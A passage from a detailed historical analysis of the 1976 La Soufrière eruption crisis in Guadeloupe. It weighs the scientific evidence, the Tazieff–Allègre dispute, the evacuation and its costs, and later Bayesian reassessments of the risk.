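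Other observations were more worrying. On 21 August the sulphur dioxide in the gas rose sharply about eight hours before an explosion, but it was back to normal by 24 August. Los Alamos found that the sulphur content of the ash rose from 1.7 per cent on 12 August to 4.3 per cent on 30 August. The ash also contained pyrite, an iron sulphide that hot water can deposit in old rock, so the extra sulphur need not have come from magma.

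The changes in the springs are harder to explain without magma. Fluorine and chlorine increased in July and August in some springs near the volcano, around Saint-Claude, Matouba and the town of Basse-Terre, while more distant springs remained stable. Both elements can come from magma. Beauducel and Besson count later modelling of chlorine pulses in the hot springs as evidence that magma was involved. But a magma chamber can release gas without sending magma upwards, so the springs could support a magmatic cause without implying that an eruption was close.

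The gas samples could not support Tazieff's claim that the gases had not changed. Feuillard and colleagues explain that people could collect gas safely only in relatively quiet periods, and that the gases reacted with one another in the sample tubes. The IPGP group could not identify any change linked to activity, but with such samples it might well have missed one.

The temperatures are odd on either reading. The steam stayed near 96°C after the first explosion and reached its highest temperature, 184°C, in December 1976, when the monthly count of earthquakes had fallen to 399 and the evacuees were going home. The vent did not cool to 96°C again until January 1979. If temperature had been a good measure of the immediate danger, the authorities would have been sending people home when the danger was greatest.

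### Tilt and magnetism

On 28 August, American scientists set up stations to measure the tilt of the ground. By 31 August the station nearest the summit had recorded 32 microradians of swelling (one microradian is a slope of one millimetre in a kilometre), while two stations further away had recorded slight sinking. The station nearest the summit then recorded sinking from 2 to 4 September.

Tazieff lists a claim of "extremely strong and fast tilt" among the alarming evidence and says it proved false. By the end of September, R. S. Fiske and W. T. Kinoshita, the Americans who had set up the tilt stations, had more than 25 sets of readings, in which the random daily variation sometimes exceeded five microradians. They tentatively concluded that magma was not inflating the volcano. Two tiltmeters at the abandoned observatory, which were more sensitive, recorded changes of only fractions of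 a microradian in five days. Before small eruptions, Los Alamos recorded short episodes of tilt that the other instruments might have missed, but it reported in October that its tilt data were difficult to interpret.

Beauducel and Besson blame the lack of significant tilt results on unsuitable installation of the instruments. Even perfect instruments might have missed pressure building up in a deep chamber, so the tilt data gave little support to either side.

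The magnetic evidence came almost entirely from the side that suspected magma. Pressure changes the magnetisation of rock slightly, so a magma chamber under increasing pressure can alter the magnetic field above it. From late August, IPGP scientists measured the field at about 15 points around the volcano and compared each reading with one from a fixed station. The differences changed by up to 15 nanotesla, but by no more than 1.5 during a quiet period in 1980–81.

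Feuillard and colleagues thought that ordinary fluctuations in the magnetic field might explain half of the change. Their model reproduced the rest with pressure changes of a few hundred bars in a chamber six kilometres deep. They called the model tentative, and its fit to the readings does not rule out other sources of stress. Tazieff did not mention the magnetic readings when he set out his case in 1979.

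### How much warning there would be

Even full agreement on these measurements would not have settled whether the prefect could safely wait. Waiting was safe only if the volcano would give a recognisable sign of danger early enough for experts and officials to identify it, decide what to do, and get people out.

Tazieff believed this condition always held. He wrote in 1979 that no known volcanic catastrophe had come at the very start of an eruption, so days, weeks or months were always available for protective measures. He thought predicting whether an eruption in progress would reach a dangerous climax was more useful than predicting when one would begin. On this view, evacuating early was very costly and brought no benefit.

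The IPGP authors answered with the Caribbean count, in which five of 16 eruptions had produced pyroclastic flows, at least two of them within two days of onset. The figures came partly from Tomblin, who had joined the request for the evacuation. Even two such cases make "always" an unsafe basis for policy.

Tazieff preferred a much larger comparison group, all eruptions worldwide, and wrote that fewer than one in several hundred endangers the population. That rate may be correct, but the group is wrong for La Soufrière because it includes every kind of volcano. Tazieff himself emphasized that volcanoes with very fluid magma are usually harmless, unlike the explosive ones with stiffer magma. A rate from volcanoes of the same kind in the same region is more relevant, even with only 16 cases.

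The evacuation time made the disagreement more serious. Tazieff had said in July that there would be at least two days' warning, but Beauducel and Besson estimate that clearing the whole area takes three days. If they are right, Tazieff's minimum was a day too short.

The two sides also left it unclear which date to count from. Steam first burst out on 8 July, so by 15 August the eruption was 38 days old and the two-day period in the Caribbean count had long passed. That count was a good reason for concern in July, as Feuillard and colleagues say. To apply it in August, the scientists had to treat the suspected arrival of magma as a new starting point.

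Tazieff's rule offered little reassurance in August either. If climaxes come as an eruption develops, one might come in the sixth week. By then his case depended on his diagnosis that the eruption was phreatic and on the hope that everyone would recognise a change in time. The false reports of fresh glass, which took five weeks to correct, show how hard that could be.

Even the Pelée comparison was ambiguous. The ash that Brousse had compared with Guadeloupe's fell before the fatal eruption of 1902, so some visible sign must have preceded it. 1902 counts as a climax at the onset only if the eruption began with the deadly cloud rather than the ash.

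At La Soufrière itself, the first explosion of the crisis was also the largest in Hincks and colleagues' ranking, and the *Timeline of the volcanic crisis from July 1975* describes it as coming out of a "blue sky". It was not a catastrophe, so it does not contradict Tazieff's rule. But anyone near the summit that morning would have had no warning from surface activity.

### "Naturalistic" and "modelistic" volcanology

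Tazieff presented the dispute as one between two ways of doing science. In his account, "modelistic" volcanologists start from a simple theory in which rising magma breaks rock, inflates the mountain and brings heat. They then look for these effects with instruments, often from a laboratory and without much experience of eruptions. He accepted that this approach had worked for volcanoes with fluid magma, such as Kilauea in Hawaii in 1959 and Krafla in Iceland in 1977, but said it had never worked satisfactorily for explosive ones.

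A "naturalistic" volcanologist, by contrast, collects as many observations as possible, looks for links between them and only then tries to interpret them. Tazieff wanted scientists to learn this on the dozen or so volcanoes that erupt almost continuously, and to pay special attention to gas. He also thought people who worked on erupting volcanoes were less easily frightened by them. He called Guadeloupe a total failure of the modelistic approach and evidence that the naturalistic one was reliable.

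He was right about the outcome. He also had good reason to complain that some colleagues drew firm conclusions from measurements they did not understand. His advice to study gases during eruptions was sensible.

But one correct forecast is weak evidence for a method. On 10 August, Tomblin's figures implied a seven in eight chance of no large eruption. Suppose an observer trusted Tomblin and Tazieff equally that day. Even if Tazieff had been certain that no large eruption would happen, its absence would favour him by only eight to seven, raising the observer's trust in his judgement from 50 to about 53 per cent. The outcome is strong evidence only against people who had been nearly sure of disaster, such as those who spoke of an irreversible process.

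During the same crisis, Juergen Kienle of the University of Alaska predicted an eruption between 14 and 18 September, a period centred on the last quarter of the moon. The volcano exploded on 14 September. Few people would base the next evacuation on the phase of the moon because of that one success, especially since Feuillard and colleagues found that the explosions came at irregular intervals.

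The crisis does not fit Tazieff's two categories well. The worst error, the report of fresh glass, was a mistake of observation, not theory, and laboratory analysis corrected it. Tazieff's own argument that earthquakes prove rock is solid is a deduction from a simple model of what lies underground. He also admitted that gas studies had hardly started, that reliable data were extremely scarce, and that their interpretation was in its infancy. These are good reasons to do more gas studies, but they are hard to reconcile with calling the approach reliable.

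He wrote that his method had succeeded in many other cases, and that luck could not entirely explain this. Many successes would be much better evidence than one volcano, but readers can't assess them without a list of all his forecasts, including any failures, and he did not give one.

### The present view of 1976

Feuillard, Allègre and their colleagues called the crisis a "still-born magmatic eruption". In their explanation, pressure rose in a magma chamber about six kilometres down, either because new magma entered it or because crystals and gas separated from the old magma until it reached a critical point. The pressure opened cracks above the chamber. Hot fluids, or less probably magma, then carried heat up to the groundwater, which absorbed it and exploded as steam. They thought the crisis might have become a true magmatic eruption if the supply of heat had been stronger.

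Despite its name, the theory does not require magma to have left the chamber, and the authors describe their model as qualitative. It is also compatible with Tazieff's description of what happened at the surface. The authors agreed with him that the explosions were phreatic, and the remaining disagreement is about the source of the energy and how close the system came to something worse.

The international committee that reviewed the crisis in November 1976 outlined another possible explanation. Movements of the earth's crust cracked hot rock or partly solidified magma already under the volcano, rainwater and seawater poured in, and the heat drove the water out as steam. In the still-born model, the cracks instead bring new heat up to the water. Seawater's role now looks doubtful, because seawater would have raised the ratio of two strontium isotopes in the ash, and Feuillard and colleagues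 found a ratio typical of fresh volcanic rock. Tectonic cracking remains possible, but it does not by itself explain the rise of fluorine and chlorine in the nearby springs.

Most later specialists have preferred the still-born eruption interpretation. Beauducel and Besson wrote in 2008 that the crisis "still can be analyzed as a failed magmatic eruption", and Hincks and colleagues classified it as one in their list of eruptions. Much of this support has come from the IPGP, whose director had been on one side of the dispute, so it is not fully independent. Still, the fast-moving earthquake swarms and the spring chemistry make a deep magmatic source more likely than not. It remains unknown whether any magma moved upwards. Beauducel and Besson also reported in 2008 that researchers had begun digitising the old seismic records to recalculate the earthquakes' depths with better models of the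 rock.

Later events and findings weakened two of Tazieff's general arguments. In 1976 he cited Montserrat as an island where earthquake crises had passed without an eruption, but Soufrière Hills began a long magmatic eruption there in 1995. He also relied on Westercamp's finding that deposits from violent eruptions made up only a small part of La Soufrière. In the summary of his 1977 report, Westercamp still held that the last magmatic eruption had produced no pyroclastic flows, but later geologists found that it had.

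Beauducel and Besson count ten collapses of La Soufrière in the last 15,000 years and place it among the most unstable volcanoes in the world. Five to seven of the collapses came with magmatic blasts or surges, which can travel sideways. According to Boichu and co-authors, the present dome grew inside a horseshoe-shaped scar left by a collapse about 3,100 years ago.

These discoveries make the August warning of a sideways flow more plausible in hindsight, although the scientists who gave it did not have this evidence. Acid water weakens the rock over time, and Hincks and colleagues warn that a major phreatic eruption could trigger a collapse and a sideways blast without any fresh magma. So even a correct diagnosis of "only steam" would not have ruled out a large disaster.

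The volcano has been restless again since 1992. Chlorine appeared in its gases in 1997, and between 2000 and 2008 gas flow, sulphur content and temperatures all rose. Boursorama reported in July 2026 that the observatory had kept La Soufrière under "reinforced vigilance" for some years. The active area at the summit has become more dangerous since May 2021 because of toxic gas, hot ejections and collapsing ground.

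Small earthquakes had become less frequent by late 2025. Carole Berthod, the observatory's director, suggested that steam can now escape through an open channel without breaking rock. Since late 2024 scientists have used volcanic vibrations to make an image of the interior down to ten kilometres. It shows a spiral conduit in the upper five kilometres that connects to magma reservoirs below. Researchers now think that La Soufrière, like Pelée and Soufrière Hills, can produce magmatic eruptions as well as steam explosions.

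Whether magma intruded in 1976 affects how much warning people might get next time. Beauducel and Besson reason that if magma did intrude, it had already reached a depth of about two kilometres. A future magmatic eruption might then come without strong warning signs or a long delay, and a moderate local earthquake could set it off. In November 2025 the authorities practised evacuating part of Saint-Claude to reception centres in the north of the island.

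## The public dispute and the return home, September to December 1976

Tazieff returned from Ecuador on 29 August, two weeks into the evacuation. He thought the danger was small, and he contradicted Brousse, who headed the government's scientific committee. Allègre, Tazieff's new superior at the IPGP, had reached the island with Aubert on 28 August.

All three were at the summit with other scientists at 10.15 the next morning when the volcano exploded. A new fracture split the south-eastern side of the dome, and blocks up to a metre across fell on a party of seven. The Smithsonian bulletins report four people injured, none seriously. Tazieff was among them, and Varet (2009) writes in *Haroun Tazieff (1914-1998) Des années Afar au secrétariat d’État (1967-1986)* that a jet of gas nearly killed him. Hincks and colleagues rank the explosion as the second largest of the crisis.

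The two sides still disagreed after this narrow escape. Tazieff's all-clear in the IPG report had not covered the summit, and this was another steam explosion of the kind he expected. Those who feared worse could point to the new fracture in the dome. On 31 August Tazieff said that people could go back to work during the day without immediate risk. The report of 85 per cent fresh glass came the same day, and Brousse and Tomblin, two of the three scientists who had asked for the evacuation, left the island. Allègre, who had not been there when they asked, became the evacuation's main defender.

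### Allègre's letter of 6 September

Georges Jobert had put Tazieff in charge of the IPGP's volcano observatories in 1973. On 6 September, Allègre (1976) wrote to Tazieff proposing to abolish his volcanology service.

Allègre gave administrative reasons. He was reorganising the institute, and he called the service "skeletal" and said that nobody had officially defined its relationship with the observatories in the Antilles. He wrote that the new structure would need someone available full time for administrative work, that neither Tazieff's tastes nor his many expeditions allowed for that, and that Tazieff had recently confirmed this in conversation.

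Allègre planned to replace the service with a department for the observatories and a group of researchers from several disciplines to study volcanoes in crisis. He hoped this group could use Tazieff's practical experience, but setting it up would take several months. Until then, Allègre would run the observatories himself and coordinate all the institute's work on volcanoes.

Some of this was fair. Tazieff had been in Ecuador during the worst weeks of August, and an unclear chain of command is a problem in an emergency. But Allègre sent the letter eight days after Tazieff contradicted the official assessment, and Allègre's plan would remove the main dissenter's authority over the observatories in the middle of the crisis. The letter does not mention La Soufrière, the ash or the evacuation.

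Varet thinks Allègre used the quarrel to gain power. He also writes that Allègre forbade the scientists on the island to speak publicly, and in particular to dispute the reports of fresh glass, but he gives no date or document for this ban. Varet worked with Tazieff from 1967 and remained close to him until Tazieff's death.

### The official report and the glass

On 14 September an explosion sent a small blast sideways and set off a mudflow eight kilometres long. The next day Allègre and Aubert issued the official scientific report. They concluded that the evidence ruled out any optimistic interpretation, that major events were likely in the coming weeks or months, and that they could not exclude an outcome that would threaten the population. Under the President's zero-risk policy, that possibility was enough to justify keeping people away.

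The Los Alamos correction about the glass came four days later. Allègre, who had just returned to the island, told the scientific team the same day that there was no fresh glass, and he told the prefect on 20 September. He passed on the correction promptly, though he may have tried earlier to stop people from disputing the glass.

Hincks and colleagues write that the report of fresh glass had a "pivotal influence" on how scientists managed the crisis. If so, Allègre and Aubert should have reconsidered their conclusions as soon as the report was discredited. Instead, the official position changed over about five weeks. On 8 October Feuillard agreed to reopen a large part of the zone. On 14 October B. Minster, who had led the IPGP's team on the island for two weeks in September, reported that magma was not involved and that a sudden major eruption had become less likely, though he still advised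 caution. Léon Steinmetz, a seismologist who had taken over the team at the end of September, supported reopening the area from Basse-Terre to Baillif on 26 October.

Sabroux gives Steinmetz much of the credit for ending the deadlock. Steinmetz brought together teams working on different hypotheses and publicly admitted mistakes, including those of his own institute. Sabroux believes this shortened the evacuation, though Steinmetz suffered somewhat for it.

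### Reopening by zone and by hour

The prefect began letting people return before the scientists agreed. On 3 September the Conseil général, Guadeloupe's elected council, said the situation was still critical and recommended maintaining the evacuation for another 30 days. On 6 September the prefect received the BRGM's official hazard map, which showed that Capesterre and Vieux-Habitants, at the edges of the evacuated zone, were much less threatened than the rest. He started the return that day. The steps below come from the timeline by Hincks and colleagues.

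| Announced in 1976 | Access |
|---|---|
| 6 September | Work from 5.30 a.m. to 6 p.m. in most of the zone; individual permits for Basse-Terre, Gourbeyre and Saint-Claude |
| 15 September | Day and night in Capesterre and Vieux-Habitants |
| 1 October (from 4 October) | Day and night in Trois-Rivières and most of Gourbeyre as well; 5 a.m. to 6 p.m. in Basse-Terre, Saint-Claude and parts of Gourbeyre and Baillif |
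| 27 October | Daily access without a permit in Baillif, Basse-Terre and lower Saint-Claude |
| 18 November (from 1 December) | All areas, including the rest of Saint-Claude |

Daytime access was a compromise that the people arguing in public had largely ignored. Residents could earn a living, but few of them slept near the volcano, so fewer would need to be evacuated in the dark. On 15 September the prefect opened two communes day and night, although Allègre and Aubert ruled out optimism the same day. On 28 September he had sirens installed where he allowed daytime access. Full access in some communes was compatible with daytime access in others because the danger depended on where people lived.

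The monthly earthquake count rose from 1,716 in September to 2,315 in October, and on 22 October the network recorded 182 shocks above magnitude 2.2 in less than three hours. The prefect still dropped the permits for daytime activity in Basse-Terre on 27 October, five days after that swarm, instead of waiting until 8 November as planned. The new findings about the ash seem to have mattered more to him than the number of shocks.

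### Tazieff's removal

On 5 October Tazieff attacked the IPGP over its mistaken reports of fresh glass. According to Varet, he also accused Allègre of keeping officials afraid in order to get more money and consolidate his power, and of piling up new instruments on a volcano he did not know.

Tazieff was right about the glass. The charge about Allègre's motives needed different evidence, and Varet repeats it without supplying any.

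On 27 October the IPGP's scientific board dismissed Tazieff as head of the volcano observatories, and he resigned from the institute. The sources give different dates for his removal. Varet writes that Allègre dismissed him in September and had the board confirm it the next month, but a court later annulled a decision dated 5 October. Allègre most likely proposed the change on 6 September, made it formal on 5 October and took it to the board on 27 October. In that case, the formal decision came on the same day as Tazieff's public attack. The attack cannot have been the original reason for removing him, because Allègre had proposed it a month earlier.

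Tazieff challenged his removal, and in 1981 an administrative tribunal ruled in his favour. The judges cited the freedom of action due to a researcher of his standing and held that removal was not an appropriate penalty, whatever failings he might have shown. They did not decide whether he had failed in his duties, and their ruling did not concern the volcano. But they treated his removal as a punishment for alleged failings, which is hard to reconcile with the administrative reasons in Allègre's letter.

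Tazieff did not want his old post back under Allègre. He ran a volcanology laboratory at Gif-sur-Yvette, near Paris, and Varet writes that Allègre excluded him from work on French volcanoes.

On the day the board dismissed Tazieff, Steinmetz, the institute's team leader, reported from Guadeloupe that there was no evidence of magma and no immediate elevated risk. Tazieff had reached much the same short-term conclusion.

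### The panel in Paris

On 8 October the prefect asked the Minister of the Interior to have an international group of experts analyse the situation and make recommendations. Beauducel and Besson attribute this request to the disagreement among the scientists. The CNRS, France's national research agency, convened the panel in Paris from 15 to 18 November. Frank Press, an American geophysicist, chaired it. The other members were:

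- Shigeo Aramaki, from Tokyo
- Franco Barberi, from Pisa
- Jean Coulomb, from the IPGP
- Richard Fiske, from the US Geological Survey
- Paolo Gasparini, from Naples
- Claude Guillemin, from the BRGM
- Gudmundur Sigvaldason, from Reykjavik

Four of the eight members had some connection with the people or work they were reviewing. Coulomb came from Allègre's institute, and Guillemin's organisation had drawn the hazard map. Fiske had helped set up the tilt stations and had told a press conference on 29 September that the unrest still needed careful monitoring. Barberi had explored the Afar region of Ethiopia with Tazieff from 1967. These connections did not all favour one side, and a panel without them would have known less about the volcano.

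The panel had to judge how much danger the population faced and what to do. It concluded that, as of mid-November, a dangerous eruption was unlikely, but that this could change. It advised letting people return, and asked for more work on the rocks, ground movements, gases and earthquakes so that scientists could detect such a change. Beauducel and Besson add that it called for better communication between scientists and the public. According to Varet, it also wanted a national committee to assess volcanic risks, and more money for research so that expert advice would not come from a single source.

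The panel took neither side and kept open both main explanations: a purely phreatic eruption and an intrusion of magma at depth. It could still advise a return because a dangerous eruption was not likely at that point under either explanation.

Hincks and colleagues record that the panel also approved the August evacuation. The summaries by Varet, Beauducel and Besson and the Smithsonian do not mention this. The approval is consistent with the panel's recommendation to return, because the panel had three more months of observations and knew that the reports of fresh glass were wrong.

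By the time the panel met, the prefect had already opened most of the zone, at least by day, and only about 7,000 evacuees remained in the reception centres. Steinmetz declared the crisis over on 17 November, a day before the panel reported. The panel's main contribution was probably its authority. A few hours after it published its report, the government announced that the last evacuees could go home on 1 December.

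### Going home while the volcano still exploded

At the end of November, many people from Saint-Claude and Basse-Terre were still refusing to return because of the frequent ashfall and gas. No one had felt an earthquake that month, but residents could see and smell the volcano's activity.

Sabroux dates the end of the evacuation to 1 December, while Hincks and colleagues give 15 December and say the zone was only partly reoccupied even then. This explains why estimates of the evacuation's length range from just over three months to six. The order lasted about three and a half months, but some families stayed away longer. The schools in Basse-Terre were due to reopen on 2 January.

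The explosions resumed on 5 January 1977, after almost two months without any. Hincks and colleagues list nine up to 1 March, all of them phreatic. Beauducel and Besson count ten, perhaps because they include an explosion on 19 January that appears only in the Smithsonian's list.

People heard the explosion of 29 January up to ten kilometres away. It threw blocks half a metre across as far as one kilometre. The Smithsonian called it the largest of the crisis, although Hincks and colleagues rank three others above it. For a night, ash on the road cut off Matouba and Papaye, the villages nearest the volcano on that side. After the last explosion, ash contaminated the drinking water, and sulphate exceeded the permitted limit. The hospitals and clinics did not reopen until 15 June, when the eruption officially ended.

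People were therefore living at the foot of the volcano during some of its strongest explosions. The explosions were consistent with the panel's forecast, which gave a low probability of a dangerous eruption but did not predict an end to steam explosions. Still, they must have been hard to explain to families whom the authorities had kept away the previous autumn because of the danger.

### The press

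The newspapers could report on both an active volcano and experts who openly contradicted each other. Devès and Ribémont cite a September 1976 headline in which *Paris Match* declared that the volcanologists' "little war" was making as much noise as the volcano. The headline presented the dispute as one between Tazieff and Brousse, although Brousse had left the island at the end of August and Allègre was by then Tazieff's main opponent.

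Komorowski and colleagues write that the public debate became a contest between the "truths" of a few strongly opinionated experts. Few people discussed how to narrow the uncertainty or how to decide sensibly despite it. The press was only partly to blame. Brousse had gone on the radio to compare La Soufrière with Pelée, and Tazieff had chosen to make categorical statements. Tazieff was also used to publicity, and The Independent's *Obituary* remarks that he "always had one eye on the camera".

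Sabroux complains that nobody seriously debated the quality of the measurements or what they meant. A journalist did examine how the experts had behaved, but only after the evacuation was over. Martine Barrère published *Imbroglio scientifico-politique à La Soufrière* in January 1977 in *La Recherche*, a French science magazine. She had been on the island during the crisis. Sabroux, who praises her courage, reports that she found three main failings:

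- scientists had concealed data
- they had published unverified results and stood by them, although the results were wrong
- neither the scientists nor the politicians had been willing to change their positions

Sabroux also links her article to a broader political argument that the long evacuation was really meant to show Guadeloupeans how helpless they were without France, and that it served to develop Pointe-à-Pitre at the expense of Basse-Terre. As Komorowski and colleagues note, the evacuation did strengthen an existing policy of moving port facilities to Pointe-à-Pitre. But this does not prove that moving the port was the motive, and the zero-risk policy, the false reports of glass and the memory of 1902 are enough to explain officials' caution.

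Maurice Mattauer, president of the Société géologique de France, organised a protest by sending a circular to 26 colleagues, asking each to write to *La Recherche* with a different argument. He offered to collect the letters first and suggest changes. He would write a dignified general reply himself, while Allègre kept out of sight.

The circular gave four reasons for protesting: that Tazieff's supporters were really attacking the IPGP as a whole, that they were attacking the scientists who had modernised the earth sciences in France, that attacking "official" science encouraged charlatans, and that the affair might reduce the number of new posts for young researchers. None of them concerned the ash, or whether people had needed to stay away for so long.

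Mattauer did have one good point. He complained that the critics had forgotten Brousse and Tomblin, who, unlike Allègre, had asked for the evacuation.

The protest failed. According to a note published with Sabroux's article, it produced only three letters, one of them from Mattauer, though Sabroux himself writes of a large correspondence. The circular also reached Barrère, and *La Recherche* printed it alongside the letters in April 1977. Sabroux adds that Allègre afterwards discouraged his researchers from publishing in the magazine. In January 1980 the appeal court in Montpellier ruled against Mattauer for his attacks on Tazieff, which it called clearly excessive. The letters appeared four years before Tazieff's victory at the tribunal in 1981, although Varet presents them as retaliation for it.

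### Three disputes in one

By autumn, people were arguing about what the volcano was doing, whether the population should stay away, and who should speak for the science. They often treated these questions as a single dispute, so being right about one seemed to settle the others.

The experts disagreed less about the volcano than the headlines suggested. They had agreed in July that the eruption was phreatic, and after the correction about the glass they broadly agreed on that again. They still could not be sure whether magma would follow. The same question came up in 1980, when Tazieff visited Mount St. Helens during its steam explosions and called it a "little Soufrière". Mount St. Helens then produced a magmatic eruption that killed 57 people.

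Even if the volcanologists had agreed about the volcano, the decision to evacuate would still have depended on the warning time and on how much hardship was worth accepting to avoid a small chance of many deaths. Someone could accept Tazieff's diagnosis and still want people out of Saint-Claude at night. Expertise in volcanoes gives no special authority on how much risk is acceptable, and Sabroux thinks Guadeloupeans should have had a say in it. Although he took Tazieff's side, he also admits that the reassuring view should have come with firm guarantees about how the alarm would be raised, but did not.

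The quarrel over who should speak was partly about rank and partly about method. Devès and Ribémont (2018), in *Communautés épistémiques et interdisciplinarité*, warn against explaining it only by the two men's personalities. They describe a conflict between specialists who estimated risk in probabilities and scientists who relied on field experience and a view of the whole volcano. The specialists called the field scientists unscientific, and were accused in turn of being blinded by numbers. Their description of the specialists fits 1976 poorly, because Tomblin was the only adviser known to have given probabilities before the evacuation. Devès and Ribémont are more convincing on the public's reaction. Local people liked Tazieff as a man of the field but distrusted Allègre as the official expert and associated him with interference by mainland France.

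Mixing the three disputes made each harder to resolve. The mistake about the glass weakened the case for expecting magma, but it did not show that the evacuation had been unreasonable when the prefect ordered it, or that Allègre had acted in bad faith. Allègre had the authority to reorganise his institute, but that did not make his reading of the volcano more likely to be right. Once Mattauer had described criticism of the IPGP as an attack on science, a geologist could hardly question the length of the evacuation without appearing to take sides.

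The personal quarrel lasted longest. Tazieff left the Société géologique de France, and after the 1980 court case a colleague urged him to rejoin. He replied that he could not until Allègre had been punished for his "crimes", the first of which was corrupting young geologists.

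## What the evacuation cost and whether it was justified

The eruption killed no one, and no one was hurt during the evacuation. But the evacuation damaged the local economy, and people lost income and spent months away from home. Komorowski and colleagues say they were away for four to six months, and rank the crisis among the most costly eruptions of the twentieth century.

The usual estimate of the loss is hard to interpret. Two sources, including Hincks and colleagues, give it as 60 per cent of the "total annual per capita Gross Domestic Product" of Guadeloupe. Taken literally, that is 60 per cent of what one average inhabitant produced in a year, which is far too little for a crisis that displaced 73,600 people. The phrase could mean 60 per cent of the whole island's annual output, or it could mean that each evacuee lost 60 per cent of a year's output per head, which would total less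 than a quarter as much.

Hincks and colleagues also give the loss in dollars, about 342 million at 1976 rates, which helps to choose between the two readings. If Guadeloupe had about 325,000 inhabitants and the loss was 60 per cent of the island's annual output, output per head was about $1,750. If the loss was instead 60 per cent of annual output per head for each evacuee, output per head was about $7,700, more than in mainland France at the time (roughly $7,000). Guadeloupe was much poorer than mainland France, so the estimate almost certainly means 60 per cent of the island's annual output.

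That share is surprisingly large, given that the evacuees were about 23 per cent of the population. If they had all produced nothing for six months, the island would have lost about 11 per cent of its annual output, less than a fifth of the estimate. The rest presumably includes relief spending, lost trade elsewhere and lasting damage to businesses, unless the estimate is too high. Some of it may not be a cost of the evacuation. Ash and acid contaminated crops, pasture and drinking water, and farmers would have suffered those losses even if everyone had stayed. The authorities were already dealing with compensation for ashfall on 29 July, more than two weeks before the general order. But the estimate also leaves out uninsured property, personal belongings and farm animals.

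The town of Basse-Terre suffered the most lasting damage. The evacuation reinforced an existing policy of moving its banana-exporting port to the more sheltered harbour of Pointe-à-Pitre, the island's economic capital. Boursorama reported in 2026 that the town had never really recovered. The evacuation can't fairly be blamed for the whole decline, but people who came home to a failing town had good reason to resent it. Komorowski and colleagues describe a population that felt abandoned, and many people there still believe that experts exaggerated the risk for political reasons.

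### From one in eight to near certainty

On 10 August Tomblin put the chance that magma was present at 25 per cent, and the chance of a large eruption if it was at 50 per cent. Together these imply a 12.5 per cent chance of a large eruption. On 16 August the prefect put the chance that nothing would happen at 1 in 10,000.

Bayes' theorem gives the strength of evidence needed to move a person from one position to the other. The person's new odds should equal the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the danger is real than if it is not. To turn odds of 1 to 7 into odds of 9,999 to 1, the ratio has to be 7 × 9,999, or about 70,000.

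The six days between the two statements included the report of fresh glass, many more earthquakes and the strongest shock of the crisis. If each new sign was ten times likelier before a large eruption than otherwise, nearly five independent signs would give a combined factor of 70,000. If each was only three times likelier, it would take about ten. The real signs were probably weaker than that, and they were not independent, because gas or steam cracking the rock could produce several of them at once.

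However, Tomblin and the prefect were describing different events. Tomblin gave the probability of a large eruption, while the prefect gave the probability of "nothing", so the prefect's "something" could include another steam explosion. There had already been five in 39 days. If explosions had continued at random at that rate, the chance of none in the next ten weeks would have been roughly 1 in 8,000, and the next one came on 21 August. So the prefect's figure may have been about right, but only for an event that could not justify moving 73,600 people. There is no time limit for either figure in the surviving record, which makes them even harder to compare.

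If the prefect did mean a disaster, the evidence did not support him. But deciding to evacuate required far less confidence than his, as the costs below show.

### A Bayesian network for 1976

Hincks and colleagues tried to work out what the probabilities should have been, given what people could observe at the time. They used a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and observations with probabilities attached, which makes it possible to infer hidden states from evidence. Theirs has 16 nodes. Five represent things that nobody could see:

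- new magma entering the chamber, at least five kilometres down
- swelling of the ground caused by a source at that depth
- disturbance of the groundwater by deep magma
- magma rising above the chamber
- disturbance of the groundwater by rising magma

Ten more nodes represent observations: recorded earthquakes, felt earthquakes, overall seismicity, shallow earthquakes, continuous tremor, two kinds of tilt measurement, steam vent activity, sulphur dioxide and fresh glass. The last node represents the outcome over the next three months, which can be no eruption, a steam eruption, a magmatic eruption or a sideways magmatic blast.

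Arrows link causes to their effects, and each node has a table of conditional probabilities. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of rising magma is 25 per cent, and that observers would detect sulphur dioxide 60 per cent of the time if magma was rising but only 20 per cent of the time if it was not. Detecting the gas is then three times as likely with rising magma, so a detection raises the odds of rising magma from 1:3 to 1:1, a probability of 50 per cent. The network makes this kind of calculation for all the observations together.

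The data were too sparse to fill in the tables, so the probabilities came from expert elicitation, a set procedure for collecting and combining experts' judgements. Seven volcanologists, including some who wrote the study, met in Bristol for two days in November 2007. For each of 62 quantities, they gave a best estimate and a range that they thought had a 90 per cent chance of containing the true value. Hincks and colleagues weighted the seven equally instead of by performance, because the group was small and its members had different specialities. They then ran the network 10,000 times, drawing new values from the combined ranges each time, so that the result reflected the experts' uncertainty.

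Until early July 1976, the calculated probability of a magmatic eruption was below 1 per cent, even at the upper end of the range. On 9 July, the day after the first explosion, the median rose to 30 per cent. It fell slightly on 13 August and peaked at the end of the month. For 31 August, the mean probabilities were about 50 per cent for no eruption and about 40 per cent for a magmatic eruption or blast, which leaves about 10 per cent for a steam eruption.

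These averages are very uncertain. Komorowski, Hincks and colleagues (2013), in *Using Bayesian Belief Networks and event trees for volcanic hazard assessment*, report that the 90 per cent range for the probability of "no eruption" was 0.8 wide on a scale from 0 to 1. They conclude that there was no real scientific basis for calling either main outcome more likely than the other. If they are right, neither Tazieff's confidence nor talk of an "irreversible process" was justified.

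The result has been useful to defenders of the evacuation, but it has several weaknesses. Most obviously, the network rated further steam explosions as the least likely outcome, yet nine more came in the three months after 31 August. It missed them partly because it did not account for the explosions already under way. Before the crisis, in early July, its upper estimate for a steam eruption was only 7 per cent, although Feuillard had said in April that an eruption was probable in July or August if the unrest continued.

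The much-quoted figure of 0.4 is for 31 August, sixteen days after the evacuation order, when the inputs included the false report of fresh glass. Without that report, the figure should have been lower. But the median had already reached 0.3 on 9 July, before anyone reported fresh glass, so the mistake can't account for most of the result.

A more serious weakness is that the experts disagreed about what shallow earthquakes meant, although these were the network's most informative observation about a future eruption. Four of the seven thought shallow earthquakes were very likely if deep magma disturbed the groundwater without rising. The other three gave far lower probabilities. Tazieff and his opponents had argued about nearly the same question in 1976, and it was still unresolved three decades later. Giving the experts equal weight turns such a split into a wide range, but it does not help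 to decide who is right.

All five hidden nodes also concern magma or its effects. Hincks and colleagues describe a rival explanation that Zlotnicki and co-authors proposed in 1992. In it, clay minerals or shifting rock seal the groundwater in, and pressure builds with no change in the magma chamber. The network has no node for this and allows for such causes only through the experts' estimates of how often each sign appears without magma. If those estimates were too low, the probability of a magmatic eruption came out too high.

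### What the experts already knew

The seven experts knew that no magma had erupted. People who know how something ended tend to think it was more predictable than it was, so hindsight would have led the experts to underestimate the danger. It therefore cannot explain why their figure of about 0.4 is so high.

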